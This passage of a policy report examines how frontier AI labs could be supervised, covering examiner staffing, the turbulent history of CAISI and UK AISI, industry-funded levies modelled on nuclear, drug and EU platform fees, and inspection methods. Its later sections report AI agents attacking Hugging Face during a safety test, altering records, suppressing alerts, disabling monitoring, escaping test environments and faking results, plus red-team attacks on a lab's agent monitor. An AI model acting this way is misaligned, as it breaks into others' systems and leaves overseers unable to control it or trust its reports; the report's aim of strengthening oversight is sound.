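UK AISI's staff also seem to have done good work. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this doesn't prove that its testers are worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations, despite its small budget and offices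 that were reportedly "crumbling". Still, the British results show that a government can do useful testing without matching the labs' salaries.

An industry body could pay more than a public agency, but it would still find it hard to match the shares that a lab gives its employees. It should not try to, because an examiner who owned shares in Anthropic would have a personal stake in every verdict on Anthropic and its rivals.

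### Whether an industry body would last

Industry bodies can last for decades, as INPO and FINRA have, but one that firms can leave whenever they like is less secure. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split SAFA's costs equally and one of them left after an unfavorable verdict, SAFA would lose a third of its income and any engineers that company had lent. SAFA's managers would know this when they wrote the verdict. Members can also withhold money without leaving, as accountants did in 2000 when they refused to pay for reviews that the SEC wanted.

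The founders' enthusiasm may not last either. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work within weeks of publishing his framework. It is mildly encouraging that Google kept working on SAFA afterward, but SAFA has not yet launched, so we don't know whether it would survive a quarrel. Its founders could reduce the risk by signing contracts to fund it for at least five years, payable even if they leave. Permanent staff would also help. Thomas argues that full-time employees who answer to the board would become loyal to the industry body rather than to any one developer.

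### CAISI since 2024

CAISI has not been very stable, despite its public funding. It has had three names in three years, and its leadership has changed more often than its name.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly becomes the first director of the US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | Kelly leaves soon after President Trump takes office |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
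| April 2026 | Collin Burns lasts four days as director, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| June 2026 | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its assessments |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, takes over as acting head |
| By October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| November 2026 | Staff are reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials |

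The new names came with new purposes. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the 2025 change a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" transformation. The latest name follows a September order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST's web page now lists resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISSI's duties, which is an odd task for an office that might one day regulate those technologies itself.

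Burns lost the job because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anyone able to lead such an office is quite likely to have worked for a frontier lab, so a president who rules out former staff of a lab he dislikes will have fewer candidates.

Fall's departure appears to have been expected. A Commerce Department official told reporters that everyone had understood his appointment to be interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, Burns's four days were the only time between April and November 2026 when CAISI had a director who was meant to stay.

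The ban on publishing probably affects recruitment as well as public knowledge. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments while agencies carried out the June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a tester who can't publish will find it harder to get the next job. CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt was not quite total. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

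Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that its staff had carried on testing models much as they had since the Biden administration. This counts in favour of career staff, whose work can continue when the director's post is vacant. But the Associated Press reports departures, without saying how many, and NIST says the team that carries out CAISI's frontier assessments isn't hiring.

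In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. An official there attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think the move could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a case, because CAISI tested Fable 5 days before the government took it offline and seems to have had little influence on the decision. Critics fear that officials will soften the findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and CAISI could lose any influence it gains through this president's staff when they leave.

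Obernolte's bill would establish CAISI in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, and it would require a director within three months of becoming law, according to PolicyRisk. It would also give the office a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and bar it from regulating, making rules or enforcing them, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. A president could still dismiss the director, and the $20 million would not be guaranteed, because the bill would only authorise the spending and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

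### Britain's institute has no statute either

UK AISI grew out of a task force that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of a government department and has no founding act of Parliament, so ministers could merge, shrink or close it without passing a law. It cannot order a lab to hand over a model. Like CAISI, it dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute.

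UK AISI has no statutory basis, yet it has outlasted the Conservative government that founded it, and by September 2026 it was working for a Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham. CAISI has no statutory basis either, so a statute cannot explain why UK AISI has done so much better. The more likely explanation is that successive British governments wanted the institute to succeed and gave its people influence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

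This support depends heavily on individuals. Leung left both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, although she remains the institute's part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's director, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took the post on an interim basis in September 2025. Nothing suggests that UK AISI is in trouble, but a prime minister who lost interest could undo much of it quickly. A statute would help most then, because the government would have to argue its case in Parliament.

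### Ways to keep good examiners

Obernolte's bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates, enough to cover roughly a quarter of the 56 examiners in the example above. NIST can already hire some experts outside the normal process, but as of December 2024 that power was due to expire in 2027 (CBO, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024). A Senate bill would extend it to 2035 (congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Higher salaries also need a steady source of income, which fees on developers could provide.

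**Fixed terms.** Kratsios wants talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". A researcher may well agree to two years in government but not to a career there. But short terms waste a lot of training. If everyone in the example left after two years, half of the examiners would leave each year, and the supervisor would need about 65 examiners instead of 56. With six-year terms, it would need about 54. The European Commission employs many specialists on temporary contracts with a six-year limit, which is long enough to make training worthwhile but forces out experienced people.

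Engineers on loan from industry bring current knowledge, and INPO has relied on them for decades. But a nuclear utility loses little when a competitor's engineer sees its control room, whereas a Google engineer on loan to SAFA might see an unreleased OpenAI model and then go back to Google. Limiting borrowed engineers to drafting rules, as Thomas proposes, avoids this problem, but then loans would do little to reduce the number of examiners a supervisor has to hire. A public agency could also borrow from universities and national laboratories, whose staff have less of a conflict of interest.

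**Cooling-off periods.** An examiner who hopes to join a lab soon has a reason to be lenient with it. For a year after they leave, US law already bars senior bank examiners from taking paid work from a bank they recently supervised. The same rule would be harsher in AI, because an examiner who had worked on models from all five leading labs could not join any of them that year. Good candidates might refuse the job unless the supervisor paid them for the year. In the example, 14 examiners leave annually, so paying each of them $250,000 would cost $3.5 million a year. This seems a reasonable price for independence, but it is more than a fifth of CAISI's current budget.

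People arriving from the labs need a rule too. For example, a new examiner could stay out of all decisions about a former employer for a year. Publishing such a rule would have addressed the worry about Burns more fairly than removing him, though it might not have satisfied a White House that was feuding with Anthropic.

AI tools could reduce the number of examiners needed. AI agents take many steps to complete a task, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at all of those steps. An agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way. Reading thousands of records of these steps by hand would take a very long time, but another AI model can read them quickly and mark the suspicious ones for a person to check. If tools like this halved the time examiners spent on each review, the staff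 in the example would fall from 56 people to 28. But the best model for the job would probably come from one of the supervised labs, and it might miss the same things as the model under test. Examiners would still have to read a sample of the records themselves, including some the tool had marked harmless.

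## How fees on developers would pay for supervision

Regulators of banks, reactors and medicines get much of their money from the companies they regulate. Under cost recovery, the law requires these companies to pay fees that add up to the regulator's costs. Taxpayers then don't have to fund the supervision of a rich industry, and the regulator's income can grow with its workload. Cost recovery would be useful for supervising AI because CAISI's current budget would leave almost nothing for computers after paying for enough examiners.

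### From a budget to an invoice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from the nuclear industry. Its calculation for this year, in *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), is a good guide to how cost recovery works.

Congress approved a budget of $971.5 million for the NRC. Taxpayers cover $152.6 million of that, for costs that licence holders don't have to pay, such as supporting state regulators and waiving fees for universities. After small billing adjustments, the industry owed $818.8 million.

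The NRC expects to collect $188.2 million of this by charging individual companies for specific work. A company that applies for a licence or undergoes an inspection usually pays $337 for each hour that NRC staff spend on it. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees and pays for work that no single company orders, such as general research. The NRC sorts licence holders into classes, works out what each class costs, and divides that cost among its members. The class of 95 operating power reactors costs $527.6 million, so the annual fee is $5.554 million per reactor, whatever its size.

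The NRC repeats the calculation every year and corrects for late and unpaid bills. Other regulators also have to deal with money left over from earlier years, so the general formula is:

annual levy = budget − excluded costs − charges for specific work − surplus carried over

Each firm then pays:

firm's fee = annual levy × (firm's size ÷ combined size of all firms)

"Size" can mean revenue, users or computing power. For power reactors, every unit simply counts as one.

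Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation costs roughly £100 million a year to run. It recovers well over 90% of that from the nuclear industry by charging operators for its inspectors' work, and a small government grant covers most of the rest.

An AI supervisor could also combine the two kinds of charge. In the staffing example above, 12 examiners spend six weeks on each model. At 40 hours a week and the NRC's hourly rate, one review would cost the developer about $970,000, and 30 reviews a year would bring in $29 million. A lab that released more models would pay more, which seems fair. But a lab would pay extra for asking the examiners for a second look, and it could save money by passing off a new model as a minor update. An annual levy avoids both problems, so it should probably provide most of the money.

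### Levies and dues

Without a statute, SAFA would have to rely on voluntary dues or contracts, and a member that disliked a finding could refuse to renew them. Under a compulsory levy, a lab would owe the same amount whatever the examiners found.

Private bodies can have this protection too. FINRA and the PCAOB, for example, both depend on payments that companies can't easily avoid. A public agency can also become dependent on voluntary help. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised the government computing power for its tests. If CAISI came to rely on that computing power, Anthropic could pressure the agency by threatening to withdraw it.

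Companies can still influence their regulator under a levy. They can lobby the legislature for a lower rate, challenge the fee in court, or offer to support a higher fee in return for a more favorable procedure. American medicine fees began with roughly this kind of offer.

### What medicine fees bought

In the early 1990s, drug companies complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new medicines. Under a law passed in 1992, the companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review deadlines. In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. Companies also pay an annual fee for approved products.

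The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and decisions came faster. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of reviewers mattered more than who paid them. Congress could therefore have sped up approvals by much the same amount by hiring reviewers with tax money, though it had not done so.

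The evidence on safety is mixed. The auditors found that 3.10% of the drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is small and based on few withdrawals. But in 2012 Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety problems than others. This looks more like an effect of deadlines than of fees. It matters for AI because Hassabis's proposal allows at most 30 days for a review, and an examiner who found an odd result two days before the deadline would be under similar pressure.

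The FDA's arrangement has had two other features that an AI supervisor should avoid. For the first ten years, the fees could pay for reviewing a drug before approval but not for monitoring its safety afterwards. An AI levy with the same restriction would pay for tests before release and leave incident investigations short of money. The fee law also expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates new performance goals with the industry before Congress votes on renewal. Renewal lets Congress correct mistakes, but the negotiations also let companies bargain over how their regulator works.

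### Europe's fee on large platforms

The closest match to an AI levy is the fee the European Commission charges under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission directly supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. By December 2025 it had designated 24 services for this supervision, including several owned by Meta and Google, and their providers pay most of the cost.

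The European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services, with adjustments for how long it has supervised each one and how many people use it. In simplified form:

service's fee = estimated costs × (users × days supervised) ÷ (sum of users × days supervised for all services)

A service with twice as many users as another therefore pays twice as much, if the Commission has supervised both for the same time. The European Commission's fee rules (2023) also cap each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, or profit, from the previous year. A company with a profit of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million. Meta calculated that its fee for 2024 would be €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

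Because the cap is based on profit, a company that loses money pays nothing, however many users it has. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports that Meta and TikTok complained about this. Their complaint has some merit, and it would have more in AI. A lab can have very high revenue and spend all of it on computing, so the cap could exempt one of the riskiest developers.

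Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over their 2023 fees, partly over how it had counted users. TikTok wanted it to use the figures companies had already reported. The Commission replied that companies counted users differently and some kept their figures confidential, so it had applied a common method to estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted the common method but not the way the Commission had adopted it. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed fee method in a delegated act, a type of regulation. The Commission must consult national experts on a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states can object to it. The Commission had instead attached the method to the individual fee decisions. The court rejected the Commission's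 argument that too much detail in the regulation would force it to revise the regulation from year to year. On 10 September 2025, the court annulled the fee decisions for both TikTok and Meta, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

Neither company got its money back. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and they worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without money for supervision. They kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission corrected the method, for up to 12 months after the rulings became final.

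By March 2026 both rulings were under appeal, so that period had not begun. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven pending cases over three years of fees. Google, Amazon, the online retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in suing. Yet every company paid its 2025 bill on time, for a total of €54.8 million. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the uncertainty over how to count users has since spread to smaller services near the 45-million-user threshold, which don't know whether the Commission will supervise them.

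An AI levy should therefore be based on a number that companies already report and auditors already check, and the law should set out the method in full. The law should also require companies to pay while they appeal. The Commission has kept working through three years of litigation because it kept receiving the fees.

The Commission's spending forecasts have been less reliable than its income. It expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because many of its 80 recruits started later than planned. The unspent €15.7 million, over a quarter of the forecast, will count towards the estimate for 2027. A new AI supervisor would probably also overestimate how quickly it could hire, and would need a similar rule for returning unspent money.

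Europe has not made such fees a general policy for technology companies. The European Commission has no plans to charge one under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that covers six technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

### New York's frontier AI office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to monitor frontier developers. Large developers will pay all of the office's direct and indirect costs of administering the law, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

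The law requires the department to charge developers "in pro rata shares", but sets no method for calculating them. The office could divide its costs equally, by revenue, or by the number of models each company offers in New York. Its broad power to make rules presumably lets it choose. Given the rulings on the European fee, the office would be wise to set the method in a formal rule rather than in the first invoices.

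A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it doesn't pay, the office can charge it an amount equal to the unpaid fee, which DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes simply as recovering the debt. That penalty looks mild compared with exclusion from New York, so the main incentive to pay is the office's power to keep a company out, if the office is willing to use it.

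DWT also warns that the RAISE Act could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. If a court struck the law down, the office would lose both its powers and its income.

### A levy on five firms

Suppose a national supervisor employs 400 people at an average cost of $500,000 each, including overheads, and spends another $100 million on computing. Its budget is $300 million, about 20 times CAISI's. Suppose also that five developers have a combined AI revenue of $200 billion a year. If an annual levy on that revenue alone funds the budget, the rate is 0.15%.

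| Firm | AI revenue | Levy at 0.15% | Levy if firm A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70 billion | $105 million | None |
| B | $65 billion | $97.5 million | $150 million |
| C | $40 billion | $60 million | $92.3 million |
| D | $15 billion | $22.5 million | $34.6 million |
| E | $10 billion | $15 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $300 million | $300 million |

The levy is small for everyone. If the firms passed all of it on, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay three cents more a month. Splitting the total equally would burden the small firms much more. Each firm would pay $60 million, which is 0.6% of firm E's revenue but less than 0.09% of firm A's.

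The supervisor's dependence on its biggest payer is more worrying. Firm A provides 35% of the money. If it stops developing frontier models, or persuades a court that it falls outside the law, the rate for the other four firms rises from 0.15% to 0.23%, and firm B has to pay half the budget. The supervisor would save some money by having one fewer firm to examine, but it would still need most of its computers and specialists. By contrast, closing one nuclear reactor would raise the annual fee for each of the others by only about 1%.

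The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, shows how this kind of dependence can go wrong. The banks' fees funded the office, and the largest bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2011 that the office had recorded serious weaknesses in Washington Mutual's mortgage lending for years without forcing the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Fees were probably only part of the reason the office was weak, but because banks could switch regulators by changing their charters, it had to worry about losing their fees. An AI supervisor would depend more than twice as heavily on its largest payer, so it would be important that labs could not switch to another supervisor.

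Thomas would reduce this dependence by charging the companies that supply computing power instead of the labs. They would pass the cost on to their customers, including those running foreign or open models on American computers. The levy would spread the cost more widely, but only a few companies would pay it directly, including Google, which also builds frontier models, and Amazon, which has a large investment in Anthropic. Regulators would also have to decide whether the levy should cover computing unrelated to frontier AI, such as weather forecasting or bank payrolls.

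A reserve is a simpler protection. With $105 million in reserve, the supervisor in the example could operate for a full year without firm A's payment. Saving that amount over five years would add $21 million a year to the budget and raise the levy to about 0.16%. The supervisor would need a legal right to keep the money, because under rules like the Commission's any surplus goes back to the companies.

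The supervisor also needs money before it can collect its first fees. It has to hire people, rent computers and write the fee rules, and developers may sue over those rules. Congress could provide a grant, or a loan that the supervisor would repay from later fees. Voluntary advances from developers would be quicker to arrange, but developers could set conditions on them while the supervisor was still writing its procedures.

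### Small firms and the meaning of revenue

A revenue threshold like New York's protects small developers, but it creates a sudden jump in fees. A company with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays its full share. If the companies above the threshold pay equal shares, the jump could give a company a strong reason to stay small or arrange its accounts so that reported revenue stays below the threshold.

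The jump disappears if every firm pays only on revenue above $500 million. In the example, this would exempt $2.5 billion of the $200 billion and raise the rate on the rest from 0.150% to 0.152%. A start-up just over the line would owe almost nothing, and the large firms' fees would barely change.

The NRC also reduces fees for small businesses and waives them for non-profit educational institutions. Taxpayers cover the difference, this year $10.4 million for the small businesses and $13.7 million for the institutions, so other companies' bills don't rise. Congress has cut the NRC's hourly rate to $154, less than half the normal rate, for companies applying to build advanced reactors. An AI supervisor could offer new developers a similar discount on model reviews without exempting them from review.

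Defining revenue is harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI, while Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. Under a levy on total revenue, Google would pay many times more than Anthropic for a similar amount of supervision. If the levy applied only to AI revenue, Google would have to decide how much of its search advertising income is due to AI, and would have good reason to choose a low figure. New York's $500 million threshold counts all revenue, including that of affiliates, which works well enough for identifying large developers but would be a poor way to divide the cost of supervision among them.

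A reasonable compromise would set each lab's fee by giving equal weight to its AI revenue and the computing power it uses for training. A company could hide some of its AI revenue inside another business, but it would find it harder to hide a data centre. Using both measures would make the formula more complicated and give companies more to dispute.

### Who decides how much to spend

Fees on companies don't by themselves make a supervisor independent of politicians. Congress approves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget every year and could cut it, even though the nuclear industry's fees cover most of it.

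The president can also influence fees. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cap its charges for certain reviews, to enforce deadlines. The NRC introduced the caps this summer, saying they would make costs predictable and push the agency to be more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that generally supports fee reform, doubted this in its *NIA Public Comments* and asked the NRC to drop the caps. The NRC still has to recover nearly all of its budget, so if a review costs more than the cap, other licence holders will presumably pay the difference.

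Fees have also not prevented the NRC from losing staff. For 2026, it budgeted for about 121 fewer people in direct regulatory work than the year before, mainly because of voluntary resignations, many of them under a government-wide programme. Its spending on support functions hardly changed, so those costs were spread over fewer working hours, and the hourly charge to companies rose from $318 to $337.

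Congress could better protect an AI supervisor's funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, spends the fees it collects without waiting for an annual vote. The EU reserves its platform fees for supervising platforms, and the Commission must report every year on what it collected and spent. Thomas would have a statute set a minimum and a maximum for the levy that funds his proposed industry body, to keep the industry from underfunding it and to limit its growth.

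Such limits need some room for shocks. Suppose the law kept the levy in the example between 0.10% and 0.25% of revenue. The supervisor could still raise its full budget if firm A left. If firm B also left, the maximum rate on the other three firms' $65 billion in revenue would raise only $162.5 million, a little over half of what the supervisor needs. Congress would then have to provide the rest or accept a smaller supervisor.

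Congress has less power to correct the mistakes of a supervisor that doesn't depend on it for money. The labs that pay the levy will complain loudest about waste, and it will be hard to separate those complaints from their wish for weaker supervision. Annual public accounts and an independent audit would help Congress judge whether the complaints are justified.

### Paying for standards separately

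Nguyen and colleagues argue that industry money should not pay for safety standards, even through a neutral body, because whoever writes the standards decides what counts as safe and as adequately tested. They want only neutral sources outside the industry to fund this work. The labs would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Any evaluator could use the tools.

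Some compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The comparison fits voluntary schemes better than a compulsory levy, because a bond issuer could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings, while a lab paying the levy could not choose its supervisor. But labs could still lobby over the supervisor's budget, and they would be tempted to seek cuts to its work on standards.

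Paying for standards separately would be fairly cheap. If 40 of the 400 people in the example wrote standards, their work would cost $20 million a year, the amount Obernolte's bill would authorise for CAISI. The levy would then pay for examiners, investigators and computers.

Neutral money is hard to find because some of the biggest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tax money brings fewer conflicts of interest but depends on Congress, and CAISI has struggled partly because Congress has given it so little. A gap in funding would do less immediate harm to standards than to examinations. If the money for standards stopped for a few months, examiners could keep applying the existing ones, whereas a supervisor that could not pay its examiners would have to stop testing models. Congress could also make a gap less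 likely by approving the money for standards several years at a time.

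## How a supervisor finds out what happens inside a lab

To find out what a lab is doing, a supervisor can test models before release, inspect the lab's records and controls, station people inside the company, or require the lab to report what goes wrong.

### Tests before release

In a pre-release test, a lab gives outside testers early access to a model, often with some technical documents. The testers report which dangerous tasks the model can do and where its safeguards fail. For example, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the company's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it.

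Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and sharply rising computing costs are putting pressure on testers, just as models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Some dangers also arise before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three: someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could misbehave during training or internal use. A car maker can crash-test a design shortly before selling it because a prototype in the factory endangers few people, but an AI company may already be using an unreleased model on its own computers.

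Internal models can be more dangerous than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code or start a training run. Developers can keep adjusting such a model for months without setting a release date, so Hassabis's 30-day review would never apply to it.

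The law on internal use is patchy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's Act applies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines key terms, such as "extensively", that help determine when the duties begin.

METR wants labs to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company, which would close much of the gap. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, so someone also has to check that the tests are secure.

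### Records and controls

An inspector can read a lab's own documents, such as risk reports, training records and logs of what its agents did, and judge whether the evidence supports the lab's claims. METR (2026) did this in May for the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reader who saw only the conclusion could not have known that Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing.

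Inspectors can also try to defeat a lab's controls. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Records are useful only if they are complete and accurate. In most industries an inspector worries that managers will leave things out of them, but in AI the models may do it too. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed tasks. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,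 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A supervisor would therefore want a copy of the logs that neither the lab's managers nor its models can edit.

A supervisor may also have too many records to read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

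### Inspectors who stay on site

American nuclear plants have had government inspectors on site since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two at each plant and reassigns them after at most seven years, so that they don't become too loyal to the people they inspect. Federal regulations require the owner to give them an office and, once they meet the plant's security and safety requirements, immediate "unfettered access" equivalent to a regular employee's. The owner's staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

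Resident inspectors walk round the plant, watch equipment tests, read maintenance records and sit in on meetings. Kwon and Casper note that they can also see monitoring data in real time. They report to the NRC, which publishes its findings and can fine the owner or close the plant. A utility that turned an inspector away would risk its licence.

Even so, two or three people can't look everywhere. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant.

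A lab would have to give inspectors a different kind of access, because much of its work happens in code, remote data centres and staff chat. An inspector with a desk and a door pass but no account on the lab's internal systems would see very little. Staffing is less of a problem, since four inspectors at each of five labs would add 20 people to the 56 examiners in the earlier example.

### Compulsory incident reports

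Mandatory incident reports give the supervisor the lab's own account of what went wrong, to use in warning other labs and looking for patterns across the industry. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Under both laws, the period begins only when the developer learns of the incident, so a lab that never notices an incident doesn't have to report it.

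Deciding what counts as an incident is also hard. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts use different definitions, but the higher number from a single company suggests that outsiders miss many cases.

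A very broad definition would create the opposite problem of too many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable, according to an Axios report cited by Fladgate. If labs sent a supervisor 20,000 reports a year and each took an hour to review, the work would take more than 11 full-time examiners, each working 1,760 hours a year. A sensible rule might require an immediate report whenever an agent enters someone else's system, and a regular summary of everything else.

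SB 53's definition is much narrower than that. It mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly read a stranger's files might not be covered.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

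Accenture also seems to fall short of Anthropic's own standard. In October Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them as expertise, independence from the lab, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives holding no shares in the lab and taking no funding from it as examples of independence.

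METR comes much closer to meeting the conditions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR makes significant use of free access to AI companies' models, but it can afford to refuse their money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

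The METR team isn't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The last exclusion could matter because a model's architecture may affect whether it reasons in text a person can read. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

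In mid-October, METR was the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

In a separate project, METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to find, in November, that the company's progress had sped up. But Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

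OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is still under discussion.
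- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It hopes to return in early 2027 to study how test results affect release decisions.
- **Goodfire**, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

It is unclear who pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than supervision. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

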